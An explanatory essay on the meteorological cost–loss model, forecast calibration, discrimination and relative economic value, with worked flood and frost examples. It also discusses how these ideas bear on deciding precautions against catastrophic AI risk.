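# When weak forecasts justify protective action: the cost–loss model and AI risk

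## The decision to protect and what a forecast adds

The cost–loss model is a simple way to decide whether to act on an uncertain warning. Meteorologists developed it for road engineers, fruit growers, airlines and others who must decide whether to pay for protection before they know whether bad weather will come. The model compares the cost of protection with the loss it would prevent, and gives the probability of bad weather above which protection is worth its cost. People who argue about catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar decision, but with far larger stakes and far worse data.

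Take a highway engineer on a winter evening when the road may freeze overnight. Salting costs the same whether or not the frost comes. Leaving the road alone costs nothing on a mild night, but on a freezing one it can mean crashes, delays and a lawsuit. Thornes and Stephenson (2001), in *How to judge the quality and value of weather forecast products*, put rough figures on this choice for a British local authority. Salting for one night costs £20,000, and a frost on unsalted roads costs £160,000. The second figure rests on an assumed benefit of eight pounds for every pound that goes into winter maintenance, so it is an illustration and not an audit. With C for the cost and L for the loss, the expenses are:

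| | The road freezes | The road does not freeze |
|---|---|---|
| Salt (protect) | C = £20,000 | C = £20,000 |
| Do not salt | L = £160,000 | 0 |

The decision rule follows in two lines. If p is the probability of frost, then:

- Protecting costs C on average, and not protecting costs p × L + (1 − p) × 0 = pL.
- Protecting is therefore cheaper when C < pL, which is the same as p > C/L.

The fraction C/L is the cost–loss ratio. Here it is 0.125, so the engineer should salt whenever the chance of frost is above 12.5%, the break-even probability. Salting can therefore be worthwhile even when frost is unlikely. If the chance of frost is 20%, the salt will be wasted on four such nights out of five, but salting costs £20,000 a night, while leaving the road unsalted costs £32,000 on average.

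Many real users have even lower ratios. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* lists published estimates of 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards and 0.01 to 0.12 for choosing how much fuel an aircraft should carry. A raisin grower with a ratio of 0.03 should protect the crop whenever the chance of damaging weather exceeds 3%.

L must be the protectable loss, the part of the damage that the protective action would prevent. If salting prevented only half of the £160,000 loss, the engineer's break-even probability would double to 25%. The protectable loss can be much smaller than the total. Thompson (1972), in *The Potential Economic Benefits of Improvements in Weather Forecasting*, surveyed American farms, businesses and other activities and put their weather losses at about $12.7 billion a year, of which adequate warnings could have averted about $5.3 billion.

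Thornes and Stephenson give three conditions for the rule: the user knows the cost and the loss in money, the user's dissatisfaction grows in proportion to the money lost, and the user knows the probability of bad weather precisely. An engineer can get reasonably close to meeting the first two. Most of the difficulty in applying the model outside meteorology comes from the third.

### What the forecast is worth to the engineer

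Even without a forecast, the engineer can use the base rate, which is the long-run frequency of the event. Meteorologists call this its climatological frequency. At High Eggborough, a site on the M62 motorway in northern England, the road surface cooled to 5°C or lower on 77 nights in the winter of 1995/96, and it froze on 33 of them. One winter is a short record, but it gives a base rate of 43% for such nights. (Over all 151 nights of the season the figure would be 22%, because a base rate depends on which occasions one counts.) Since 43% is well above 12.5%, the cheaper of the two fixed policies is to salt on all 77 nights, for £1.54 million. Never salting would have cost £5.28 million. Choosing the cheaper fixed policy from the base rate alone is called the base-rate strategy, and a forecast has value only if using it does better than this strategy.

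Forecasts from the Met Office, Britain's national weather service, did beat salting every night at High Eggborough, though by less than one might expect from forecasts that were right on 87% of the nights. They predicted 29 of the 33 frosts and raised six false alarms. An engineer who followed them would have paid £1.34 million for 35 nights of salting and four unsalted frosts. The four missed frosts account for nearly half of that. Perfect forecasts would have reduced the bill to £660,000, so the real forecasts saved £200,000 out of a possible £880,000. Meteorologists call the ratio of those two savings, about 0.23, relative value.

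These were yes/no forecasts, so someone at the forecasting office had to decide how likely a frost must be before the forecast reads "frost". Wilks, in *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts*, objects that a forecaster who does this is making the user's decision without knowing the user's costs. A threshold of 50% would suit someone with a cost–loss ratio of 0.5 but would serve the engineer badly. If the forecaster states the probability instead, each user can compare it with their own ratio. This separation matters for AI too, because people often treat "how likely is it?" and "is that likely enough to act?" as one question.

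Wilks adds that a forecast has economic value only if it sometimes changes what the user does. If every probability the engineer receives is above 12.5%, the engineer salts every night, as they would have done using the base rate alone.

### Skill, calibration and discrimination

Skill is how much better a forecast scores than a simple reference, usually the base rate. *Forecast verification*, a website that meteorologists maintain, gives the example of forecasting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season. Such forecasts are nearly always right but have no skill, because anyone who knew the climate could have made them.

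The usual score for probability forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of an 80% chance of frost scores 0.04 if frost occurs and 0.64 if it does not, so lower is better. Skill is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's Brier score to the score from always forecasting the base rate. Zero means no improvement on the base rate, and a negative number means the forecaster did worse.

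The raw Brier score is misleading for rare events. If an event happens once in a hundred occasions, a person who gives it a probability of zero every time gets a score of 0.01, which is close to the perfect score of 0 but reflects no skill.

The score depends on two separate qualities, calibration and discrimination. A forecaster is calibrated, or "reliable" in meteorology, when stated probabilities match observed frequencies over a set of forecasts. For example, frost follows on 30% of the nights for which a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance. A forecaster discriminates by giving higher probabilities when the event follows than when it does not, and might average 70% before frosty nights and 20% before mild ones.

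A forecaster can have good calibration without discrimination, or the reverse. Suppose that 30 nights out of 100 are frosty and that two forecasters, Ann and Bob, cover all of them. Ann says 30% every night. Her calibration is perfect, but her forecasts don't distinguish frosty nights from mild ones. Bob says 60% before every frosty night and 50% before every mild one. His discrimination is perfect, since the higher number always means frost, but his calibration is poor, because frost follows all of his 60% forecasts and none of his 50% forecasts. Ann's Brier score is 0.21, the same as the base rate's. Bob's is 0.223, which is worse, so he has negative skill by this measure.

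Yet Bob is the one worth hiring, provided that somebody has kept a record of his forecasts and the outcomes. From that record, the engineer could learn to read his 60% as "frost" and his 50% as "no frost", which would make his forecasts perfect. Richardson describes this kind of relabelling as the general remedy for miscalibrated weather probabilities. Relabelling can't do the same for Ann's forecasts, because she gives the same number every night. Without a record, the engineer wouldn't know how to relabel Bob's forecasts and would salt every night whichever forecaster was on duty, because both always give numbers above 12.5%.

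Real forecasts show the same split in a milder form. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) compares day-ahead solar flare forecasts from several institutions. Trinity College Dublin's forecasts separated flare days from quiet days better than the Korean Space Weather Agency's. But the Dublin probabilities were too high, and their Brier score was worse, at 0.193 against 0.184.

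### Where the model came from

The Swedish meteorologist Anders Ångström published a version of the model in a 1922 article on the effectiveness of weather warnings, and E. G. Bilham published a similar one in *Nature* the same year. Both versions were for yes/no forecasts. According to Wilks, the form with probabilities dates from 1950, when J. C. Thompson presented it as "the principle of calculated risk" and Irving Gringorten derived an equivalent. Gringorten wanted to show why forecasters and decision-makers should keep to their separate jobs. Thompson returned to the subject in 1955 with Glenn Brier, after whom the Brier score is named.

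Allan Murphy then connected the model to the scoring of forecasts. In 1966 he proved that averaging a forecast's relative value over users whose cost–loss ratios are spread evenly from 0 to 1 gives the Brier skill score, the measure of skill described above. Palmer and Richardson (2014) still use this result in *Decisions, decisions…!* to explain their headline scores. But real users' ratios are rarely spread evenly, and if most are low, as Richardson's examples suggest, a forecast can look poor on the Brier score and still be useful to the people who need it. In 1977 Murphy showed that fully calibrated probabilities are worth more than either the base rate or yes/no forecasts at every cost–loss ratio. Uncalibrated probabilities don't guarantee this advantage, although in the cases he examined it mostly survived moderate miscalibration.

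The cost–loss model found its largest modern use at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The centre runs its weather model many times from slightly different starting conditions, producing a set of runs called an ensemble, and takes the share of runs that produce an event as the event's probability. In the 1990s, many users did not know how to make a yes/no decision from an ensemble's range of possible futures. In *Evaluation of ensemble forecasts*, Richardson recalls that he and Tim Palmer turned to the cost–loss model in the late 1990s to show them how. ECMWF's technical memorandum on the method, *Skill and relative economic value of the ECMWF Ensemble Prediction System* (1998), uses the engineer's rule of acting when the probability exceeds C/L.

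### The same decision about AI

In the case of AI, a catastrophe that AI causes takes the place of the frost, and a precaution such as mandatory safety tests or a delay in building more powerful systems takes the place of the salt. Some people hold that even a small or doubtful probability of catastrophe justifies precaution because the loss is so large. A huge L makes C/L tiny. If a precaution costs a thousandth of the loss it would prevent, the break-even probability is 0.1%. The precaution is then justified whether the risk is 1% or 10%, and a government does not need to know which before it acts. Others hold that these probabilities are too poorly grounded to use at all. The rule cannot settle this dispute by itself, because it takes p as given and the dispute is largely about p.

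To settle the question, a decision-maker would first have to establish the costs and losses. L is the loss that a particular precaution can be expected to prevent, which may be less than the full loss from the catastrophe. If safety tests would avert one catastrophe in ten, only a tenth of the loss counts toward L, and a break-even probability of 0.1% rises to 1%.

We also don't know whether AI forecasters are well calibrated, meaning that events to which they give 5% happen about 5% of the time. Weather forecasters once had the same problem. The US Weather Bureau made rain probabilities a nationwide product in 1965. The following year, the meteorologist Edward Epstein wrote that, before seeing any results, he would have read a forecast of 50% as possibly meaning anything from 20% to 80%. By 1980, as Wilks recounts, half a year of American rain forecasts supplied some 12,000 cases to check.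 AI forecasters are roughly where Epstein was, and nobody can gather thousands of outcomes for a catastrophe that would happen at most once or twice. However, Epstein's doubt would not have changed the raisin grower's decision, because 20% and 80% are both far above the break-even point of 3%. Uncertainty about a probability matters most when the plausible range includes the break-even point.

Skill is harder to measure, because it is defined as improvement over a reference forecast. For frost, the reference is the base rate. An AI catastrophe has no observed frequency to use as a base rate, so any test has to rely on questions about AI that do resolve, and someone then has to argue that success on those questions carries over to forecasts of catastrophe.

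The forecasters' skill may stay unknown for as long as the decision is open. A decision-maker who refuses to use any probability must still choose between the two rows of the expense table, and the expense of taking no precaution is still L if the catastrophe comes. So the decision-maker needs a way to choose when p is in doubt, and the cost–loss rule does not supply one.

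## How much a weak forecast is worth

Even if a forecaster's measured skill is poor, the forecasts can be worth a lot of money to some users.

In an invented town, heavy rain floods ground floors on 20 days in every 1,000, a base rate of 0.02. A warning service predicts 14 of the 20 floods, so its hit rate (H) is 0.7. It also issues warnings on 98 of the 980 days without a flood, so its false alarm rate (F) is 0.1.

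| | Flood | No flood | All days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 14 | 98 | 112 |
| No warning | 6 | 882 | 888 |
| All days | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Seven out of eight warnings are false. The service is right on 896 days out of 1,000, while someone who never issued a warning would be right on 980.

Suppose a shopkeeper can carry the stock upstairs for £2,000 a day and loses £100,000 if it is on the ground floor during a flood. The cost–loss ratio is 0.02. Over 1,000 days, moving the stock every day costs £2 million, and so does never moving it. A shopkeeper who follows the warnings pays £224,000 for 112 days of carrying and £600,000 for the six floods that come without a warning, or £824,000 in all. Perfect forecasts would reduce the total to £40,000. The warnings save £1,176,000 out of a possible £1,960,000, which is a relative value of 0.60.

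So the shopkeeper gets 60% of the benefit of perfect forecasts from a service whose warnings are nearly always false. This is possible because the 98 false alarms together cost £196,000, which is less than two floods would cost.

The factory next door would also lose £100,000 in a flood, but it has to shut for the day to protect itself, which costs £20,000, so its cost–loss ratio is 0.2. Following the warnings costs the factory £2.84 million over the 1,000 days, more than the £2 million it would lose by never protecting.

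### The formula for relative value

The same sums work for any user. Write s for the base rate and r for the user's cost–loss ratio, and measure each expense as a fraction of L, averaged over all days. Richardson compares three expenses:

- The base-rate strategy costs r if the user always protects and s if the user never does. The user picks the smaller.
- Perfect forecasts cost s × r, because the user protects only on the days when the event comes.
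- The real warnings cost r × [sH + (1 − s)F] + s(1 − H). The square bracket is the share of days with a warning, and the last term is the share of days when the event comes without one.

In these terms, relative value is:

V = (base-rate expense − expense with warnings) / (base-rate expense − expense with perfect forecasts)

Putting in the three expenses and simplifying gives one formula for users whose ratio is above the base rate and another for users below it:

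- If r is above s, V = H − F × [r/(1 − r)] × [(1 − s)/s].
- If r is below s, V = (1 − F) − (1 − H) × [(1 − r)/r] × [s/(1 − s)].

For the factory, the two square brackets multiply to 12.25, so V is 0.7 − 0.1 × 12.25, or about −0.53. Each false alarm lowers V a lot because protection is expensive. For users whose cost–loss ratio is below the base rate, the multiplier applies to 1 − H, the share of events that come without a warning.

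When r equals s, the brackets cancel in both formulas and V is H − F. As r moves away from s in either direction, the multiplier grows and V falls, so relative value peaks at H − F for the user whose cost–loss ratio equals the base rate. In the flood example the peak is 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, which is the shopkeeper's value.

Richardson explains why in *Obtaining economic value from the EPS*, an article about ECMWF's ensemble. At the peak, always protecting and never protecting cost the same, so the base rate doesn't help users choose between them and a forecast can add the most value. For users far from the peak, one of these fixed policies is already cheap and hard to improve on.

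### Who gains from a yes/no warning

The decision rule also determines which users gain from the warnings. Floods come on 14 of the 112 days with a warning (12.5%) and on 6 of the 888 days without one (about 0.7%). A user whose cost–loss ratio is above 0.125 should therefore not protect even after a warning, and a user whose ratio is below 0.007 should protect even without one. Only users with ratios between these two figures gain by following the service, because the warning doesn't change the best choice for anyone else.

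The table shows the costs over 1,000 days for six users who would each lose £100,000 in a flood. The first is a museum that can put up flood boards for £500 a day.

| User's C/L | Cheaper fixed policy | Following the warnings | Perfect forecasts | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 (museum) | Always protect: £500,000 | £656,000 | £10,000 | −0.32 |
| 0.01 | Always protect: £1,000,000 | £712,000 | £20,000 | 0.29 |
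| 0.02 (shop) | Either: £2,000,000 | £824,000 | £40,000 | 0.60 |
| 0.05 | Never protect: £2,000,000 | £1,160,000 | £100,000 | 0.44 |
| 0.1 | Never protect: £2,000,000 | £1,720,000 | £200,000 | 0.16 |
| 0.2 (factory) | Never protect: £2,000,000 | £2,840,000 | £400,000 | −0.53 |

Like the factory, the museum loses by following the warnings, but for the opposite reason. Protection costs it so little that it should always keep the boards up. If it followed the warnings, the boards would be down for the six floods in twenty that the service misses.

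This also explains why the highway engineer at High Eggborough got a relative value of only 0.23 from forecasts far better than these. The road froze on 4 of the 42 nights when no frost was forecast (9.5%) and on 29 of the 35 nights when frost was forecast (83%). The engineer's cost–loss ratio of 12.5% is barely above the lower figure. A user with a ratio of 43%, the base rate there, would have got a relative value of 0.74 from the same forecasts.

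Thornes and Stephenson also compared two companies' snow forecasts for High Eggborough that winter, and the less accurate company's forecasts were much more valuable. Snow fell on 16 of the 77 days. Provider A was right on 81% of days and Provider B on 79%. But Provider A missed seven of the snow days, while Provider B missed only one and gave 15 false alarms, so half of its snow forecasts were wrong. For a user with the engineer's ratio of 0.125, Provider A's forecasts had a relative value of 0.08 and Provider B's 0.64.

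A forecast must be compared with the cheaper fixed policy, whether that is always protecting or never protecting, or its value will be overstated. Thornes and Stephenson compare the frost forecasts with salting every night, even at high C/L ratios, so their listed values keep rising with C/L and reach 0.84 at a ratio of 0.8. A user with that ratio would do better never to salt than to salt every night, and compared with never salting, the forecasts' value is 0.15. Anyone arguing about precautions against AI can make the same mistake by comparing a warning system with an expensive policy that nobody would choose, or with doing nothing when constant protection would be cheaper.

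### Why probabilities serve more users

The factory can't use the town's warnings, but the forecasters may know something that would help it. On some of the 112 days with a warning they were probably quite confident of a flood, and on others they thought it merely possible. Suppose that they publish four probabilities in place of the two messages, and that their record looks like this:

| Stated probability | Days | Floods |
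|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 | 6 |
| 8% | 100 | 8 |
| 1.3% | 388 | 5 |
| 0.2% | 500 | 1 |

The top two rows are the 112 days that used to carry a warning, and the bottom two are the 888 that did not. With the same knowledge of the weather, the forecasters now report information they used to leave out.

The factory now shuts only when the probability is 50%. Its 12 closures cost £240,000 and the 14 floods on days it stays open cost £1.4 million. The total is £1.64 million, compared with £2 million if it never protected. The forecast's relative value to the factory rises from −0.53 to about 0.23. The museum puts up its boards on all but the 500 safest days and pays £350,000 instead of £500,000, which gives a relative value of 0.31. The shopkeeper protects on the same days as before, and the value stays at 0.60. The forecast now benefits users with cost–loss ratios from 0.002 to 0.5, compared with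 0.007 to 0.125 before.

Each user in effect turns the probabilities into a yes/no warning by choosing a threshold, which sets the warning's hit rate and false alarm rate. With a low threshold, a user catches more events but gets more false alarms. This suits users with a low C/L, while a high threshold suits the factory, whose C/L is high. If the probabilities are calibrated, the best threshold is the user's own C/L.

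A useful forecast can be worth nothing to someone who acts on it at the wrong threshold. Richardson examined ECMWF forecasts from early 1998 of unusually warm air over Europe six days ahead. A user with a cost–loss ratio of 0.1 who acted whenever the probability reached 10% would have got 40% of the value of perfect forecasts, but none of it if they had waited for the probability to pass 50%. People who dismiss a warning because the event is "unlikely" are in effect using a threshold of about 50%, whatever their costs and losses.

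Weather centres found the same advantage in their own forecasts. When Richardson tested five-day-ahead forecasts of more than 1 mm of rain in a day, a single run of ECMWF's model was worth nothing to users with cost–loss ratios below about 0.2 or above about 0.6. The ensemble's probabilities helped many of those users and were worth more than the single run to everyone in between.

That comparison favours the ensemble because it uses far more computing power than a single run. *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts*, from the American government's forecasting centres (NCEP), removed this advantage by comparing one detailed run with 14 coarser runs that together used about the same computing power. One day ahead, the single run was better only for users with cost–loss ratios between 0.2 and 0.5. From three days ahead, the 14 runs were better for all users. Forecasters could also make a single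 run more valuable by using its past record to convert it into probabilities, as the paper acknowledges.

Users with very low ratios need forecasters who can tell one small probability from another. The museum gained only because the forecasters could separate days with a 0.2% chance from days with a 1.3% chance. An ensemble of 50 runs can't do this by counting the runs that predict the event, because one run is already 2% of the total. In Richardson's idealised calculations for an event with a base rate of 0.01, users with low ratios kept gaining as the ensemble grew to several hundred runs, although the Brier skill score showed little benefit beyond 30 to 50.

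### What the Brier skill score averages

The Brier skill score can miss gains of this kind because it averages over users, most of whom are very different from the museum. Murphy showed in 1966, with a short derivation, that the score equals the forecast's average value over users whose cost–loss ratios are evenly spread.

Suppose a large group of users all face the same potential loss L, and their cost–loss ratios are spread evenly from 0 to 1. A forecaster gives them all a probability p, and each user protects if p is above their own ratio.

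- Suppose the event does not come. A share p of the users protected for nothing. Their ratios run from 0 to p, so they wasted p/2 each on average. Spread over the whole group, the waste is p²/2.
- Suppose the event does come. A share 1 − p of the users did not protect and lost 1 each (in units of L), when they could have paid their own ratio instead. They lost (1 − p)/2 more than necessary on average. Spread over the whole group, that is (1 − p)²/2.

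Both results are half the forecast's Brier score, so the group's average avoidable expense is half the average Brier score. The same holds when everybody relies on the base rate. Subtracting the average expense with the forecasts from the average expense with the base rate, then dividing by what perfect forecasts would save, gives the Brier skill score. This score is the group's total saving as a share of the largest possible total, which differs slightly from the average of the users' individual V values.

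This average can hide a high value to some users, as it does for the town's warnings. If the service gave a probability of 12.5% on days when it would have issued a warning and 0.7% on other days, its forecasts would have a Brier skill score of 0.07. The score is low despite the shopkeeper's value of 0.60 because, when users' ratios are spread evenly from 0 to 1, seven-eighths of them have ratios above 0.125 and get nothing from the service. If the ratios were spread evenly from 0 to 0.1 instead, the same forecasts would have an average value of 0.39.

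Richardson found almost the same pattern in real forecasts, made five days ahead, of more than 20 mm of rain in a day. The forecasts covered the northern hemisphere outside the tropics during the winter of 2001–02, and the event's base rate was 0.02. The ensemble's Brier skill score was 0.06, which looks close to useless, but its peak relative value was about 0.6. Nearly all of the value went to users with low cost–loss ratios.

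The same forecasts scored much higher on another common measure, the ROC skill score, which compares hit rates with false alarm rates at every possible threshold. Their score was 0.65. Richardson suggests treating the Brier skill score as a lower bound on a forecast's value and the ROC skill score as an upper bound. These bounds are sensible for the value to a group of users with mostly low cost–loss ratios, but a single user can still get less value than the lower bound, as the factory does.

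Estimates of monetary savings can also depend, unnoticed, on the assumption that users are evenly spread. Palmer and Richardson suppose that perfect forecasts would save the European economy €100 billion, and calculate that forecasts with a score of 0.2 would save €20 billion. Their score averages over different amounts of rain as well as over users. The conversion from score to savings holds only if the economy's costs and losses are spread just as evenly, and the few measured ratios suggest that they aren't.

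The cost–loss ratios in Richardson's list, for raisins, orchards, aircraft fuel and road salting, all lie between 0.01 and 0.125. If these users all faced the town's floods and had only its yes/no warnings, the raisin grower would get a relative value of 0.55 and the orchards between 0.44 and 0.60. The airline would get between 0.03 and 0.60, depending on the flight. The road engineer would get nothing, because 0.125 is the upper limit of the range in which the warnings have value. Four estimates are weak evidence about users in general, but Richardson also expects low ratios to be more common than high ones, because people seldom set up a routine for protection that costs nearly as much as the damage.

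For AI, a poor overall score would not show that forecasts of catastrophe are useless for policy. If precautions cost little compared with the loss they prevent, the governments and companies deciding on them have low cost–loss ratios, to which the Brier skill score gives little weight. Evidence that the forecasts are useful would still have to come from elsewhere. The shopkeeper's 0.60 depends on a hit rate seven times the false alarm rate, and both rates had to be established by counting floods.

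### How AI weather models are tested

Relative value has become a regular test for weather models that learn from past data. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) used it to compare Google DeepMind's model of the same name with ECMWF's ensemble on extreme heat and tropical cyclones. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) applied the same kind of test to FGN, a later DeepMind model.

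The developers follow the procedure above on a larger scale. They pick an event, such as a temperature in the top tenth for that place and season, and take the share of the model's runs that produce it as the probability. They then calculate, for many cost–loss ratios, what users who followed the forecasts would have paid over a year or so of real weather, and plot V against C/L. The ratios are usually hypothetical. Price and colleagues use illustrative ratios of 0.05 for staging relief supplies before a heatwave and 0.01 for preparing for a cyclone.

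A modest reduction in forecast error can come with a much larger increase in value. In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting*, Almeida, Otero and colleagues (2026) modified Aardvark Weather, an AI model that makes one forecast at a time directly from raw observations. They added random variation inside the model so that it produces 49 different forecasts, then tested both versions on unusually high and low values of temperature, wind and pressure. Ten days ahead, the average of the 49 forecasts had an error about 14% smaller than the single forecast's. The peak relative value more than quadrupled, from 0.07 to 0.32, because users could now choose their own thresholds.

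*MW-Nowcast* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gain from a Microsoft model that forecasts rain over the next few hours. The model's forecasts of intense rain four to six hours ahead had positive value over a broad range of cost–loss ratios, while the older methods in the comparison had almost no value.

Published curves can measure two different kinds of value, depending on how the developers set the threshold for acting. In *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (Rauba, Cikojević and colleagues, 2026), each simulated user acts when the stated probability exceeds the user's C/L, so any miscalibration lowers the value. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) instead uses the threshold that would have worked best for each ratio. The paper labels the result potential value,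 because a road engineer choosing a threshold in advance might do worse. With a long record the difference is small, since the engineer can find the best threshold from past winters. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no such record, so the people who rely on them could get only the first kind of value.

Rauba and colleagues found that the models they tested, including good ones such as FGN and ECMWF's ensemble, were of little help to users with cost–loss ratios below 0.01 when the event was extreme rain, wind or pressure. A user can have a ratio this low without being risk-averse, although the paper calls such users extremely risk-averse. The museum, for example, has a ratio of 0.005 and cares only about its average bill. Such users gain from a forecast only if it identifies days when the event's probability is below their ratio. Until a forecaster can do that, they should keep protecting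 every day.

*Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025) tests weather models more strictly. It uses each forecast to find the action with the lowest expected cost, then compares that expected cost with the actual cost. It compares them case by case because errors in opposite directions can cancel in an average and make a model look more dependable than it is.

### Protection without any forecasting skill

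A forecast with no skill has equal hit and false alarm rates. Suppose the town's service issued its 112 warnings on days chosen at random. The chance of a flood would then be 2% with or without a warning. The peak value, H − F, would be zero, and no user could do better with the warnings than with the base-rate strategy.

But the base-rate strategy may be to protect every day. By always keeping its flood boards up, the museum saves £1.5 million over 1,000 days compared with never using them. It needs no forecast to do this, only the knowledge that floods come on about 2% of days and that its cost–loss ratio is 0.005. Relative value, V, excludes this saving because it measures only what a forecast adds to the better fixed policy. Perfect forecasts would save the museum a further £490,000, less than a third as much.

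Two kinds of evidence can therefore justify a precaution. Constant protection is worth its cost if the event's base rate is above C/L, regardless of the forecasters' skill. Protecting only after a warning requires forecasters who can tell dangerous occasions from safe ones well enough that the event's frequency is above C/L after a warning and below C/L without one.

Some AI precautions are constant, such as a rule that companies must always guard their most capable models against theft. Others are triggered by a forecast, such as a rule that a company must stop training a model when a safety test gives an alarming result. If the test can't distinguish dangerous models from safe ones, the second rule is worth no more than stopping at random, but this is no reason to reject the first. Showing that AI forecasters have no skill therefore weakens only the case for precautions that depend on forecasts.

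The critic's better objection to constant protection is that deciding on it requires a known base rate. The museum can count floods, but any base rate for an AI catastrophe is somebody's judgement, which is less reliable than a count. The formulas above also behave differently as a base rate shrinks towards zero.

Constant protection also costs C in every period, so the probability has to cover the same period. Suppose a precaution costs a thousandth of the preventable loss each year, and the chance of catastrophe is 10% over a century. If the risk is the same every year, it is about 0.105% a year, so the precaution's expected benefit is only slightly more than its cost. Comparing the 10% directly with the annual cost of 0.1% would make the benefit look a hundred times the cost.

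An unskilled forecaster can also be valuable when the base rate is unknown. Ann, who forecast a 30% chance of frost every night, had no skill, and her forecasts had no relative value to an engineer who already knew the base rate. But they would have been worth a great deal to a new engineer who believed that the road hardly ever froze, because 30% was correct on average and well above the 12.5% at which salting pays. People deciding about AI are in the new engineer's position. An unchanging probability of catastrophe could be enough to justify constant precautions, even if the forecaster couldn't say which year or which system was dangerous, as long as both the forecast and the true risk were above C/L.

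## How well calibrated a forecast must be for a decision

A user who protects whenever the stated probability exceeds C/L takes the forecaster's numbers at face value. If the forecasts are calibrated, the user's costs are on average no higher than with the base-rate strategy. This holds for every cost–loss ratio, even if the forecaster knows very little.

To see why, we can consider all the occasions on which the forecaster states the same probability p. As before, r is C/L, and expenses are measured as fractions of L.

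- If p is above r, the user protects and pays r.
- If p is below r, the user does not protect. Because the forecasts are calibrated, the event comes on a share p of these occasions, so the user pays p on average.

In both cases the average expense is min(r, p), the smaller of r and p. The user's average expense over all occasions is therefore the mean of min(r, p). This mean is at most r, because min(r, p) is never above r. It is also at most the mean of p, which for calibrated forecasts equals the base rate, s. So the user's average expense is at most min(r, s), the average expense of the base-rate strategy.

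The function min(r, p) rises linearly with p until p reaches r and then stays flat. It is therefore concave, so its average over the forecasts is never above its value at the average forecast. The difference is the value of the forecasts. Suppose a calibrated forecaster says 1% on half of all days and 5% on the other half, so that the base rate is 3%. A user with a cost–loss ratio of 0.03 has an expected cost of 0.01 on the first half and 0.03 on the second. The average is 0.02, compared with 0.03 for the base-rate strategy. A user with a ratio of 0.1 never takes protective action, so their expected cost is 0.03 with or without the forecasts.

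*U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to any decision with limited stakes, including decisions with many possible actions. It also shows that slight miscalibration can do only slight harm. If a user's payoffs lie between −1 and 1, the total shortfall against the base rate is at most four times the total calibration error. That error is the sum, across all stated probabilities, of the gap between the number of events each probability implied and the number that occurred.

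Kleinberg and colleagues use a simple case to show that a forecaster can have a good Brier score and still leave some users worse off than if they had ignored the forecasts. Suppose an event occurs on 50 days out of 100, and a forecaster who says only 0% or 100% is right on 80 of the days, with the errors split evenly. The Brier score is 0.20, better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. In cost–loss terms, the user in their example has a ratio of 0.1, so protecting on one day costs 0.1L, where L is the loss from an unprotected event. Always protecting would cost this user 10L over the 100 days. Following the forecasts costs 15L, made up of 5L for 50 days of protection and 10L for the ten events that follow a forecast of 0%. The user would therefore do better to ignore the forecasts and always protect, even though the forecaster has skill. Other bounded scoring rules of this type have the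 same problem, because some forecasts can score as well as always forecasting the base rate and still leave some user much worse off.

### When a wrong probability costs nothing

The user in that example loses money because events follow 20% of the "0%" forecasts, and the user's 10% threshold lies between 0% and 20%. More generally, suppose a forecaster states a probability q, and the event follows on a share f of those occasions.

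- If r lies between q and f, the user takes the wrong action and loses the gap between r and f, times L, on each occasion.
- If q and f are on the same side of r, the user takes the right action and loses nothing.

Suppose a forecaster says 10% when the true frequency is 2%. A user with a cost–loss ratio of 0.05 protects and pays 0.05L each time, when not protecting would have cost 0.02L on average, so the error costs this user an average of 0.03L per forecast. A user with a ratio of 0.01 should protect at either probability, and one with a ratio of 0.2 should protect at neither, so the error costs them nothing.

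The size of the forecaster's error hardly matters here. The first user would still have lost 0.03L if the forecast had been 90%, but would have lost nothing if it had been 4%, which is still twice the true probability.

The direction of the error matters. Overstating the probability costs the user at most C, for needless protection, while understating it can cost up to L − C, though only if the event is nearly certain. When C/L is 0.05, these limits are 0.05L and 0.95L.

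Expected calibration error, the usual summary of miscalibration, is the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. It doesn't take into account the user's threshold for acting. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, give the example of a forecaster who says 40% on half the days, when it rains on 20% of them, and 60% on the other half, when it rains on 80%. The expected calibration error is 20 percentage points. A person who takes an umbrella when rain is more likely than not loses nothing from this error, because the stated probability and the true frequency are always on the same side of 50%. But a user with a cost–loss ratio of 0.3 would protect every day, since both stated probabilities are above 30%, at an average expense of 0.3L per day. Someone who knew the true frequencies would protect on only half the days and have an average expense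 of 0.25L.

### Recalibrating from past forecasts

The remedy is the same relabelling that made Bob's frost forecasts useful, which replaces each stated probability with how often the event happened after past forecasts of that probability. This requires a record of past forecasts and outcomes that meets some demanding conditions.

Wilks (2000), in *Diagnostic Verification of the Climate Prediction Center Long-Lead Outlooks, 1995–98*, examined four years of official American forecasts of whether coming months and seasons would be cool, near normal or warm, and dry, near normal or wet. The outlooks had very little skill compared with a constant forecast of one third for each category. The main reason was that the forecasters had not allowed for the period being warmer and wetter than 1961–90, which they used as "normal". In the seasonal forecasts with the shortest lead time, the average probability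 they gave to a warm season was 35%, but 49% of the seasons were warm.

Yet the temperature forecasts discriminated well. When the forecasters raised the probability of a warm season, warm seasons did become more frequent, and by more than the forecasters' own numbers implied. Wilks proposes a simple correction:

adjusted probability = a × (stated probability − average stated probability) + observed frequency

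The number *a* stretches or shrinks the forecasts around their average. The line that Wilks fitted to the short-lead warm forecasts has a slope of 1.85. Using that slope for *a* changes a stated 50% to 1.85 × (0.50 − 0.35) + 0.49, or about 77%. A user with a cost–loss ratio of 0.6 who took the 50% at face value would wrongly have done nothing.

The correction can't help where forecasts don't discriminate between outcomes. In the north-central and north-eastern states, dry or wet seasons mostly occurred less often when the forecasts gave them higher probabilities, and Wilks judges those rain forecasts probably useless for any purpose.

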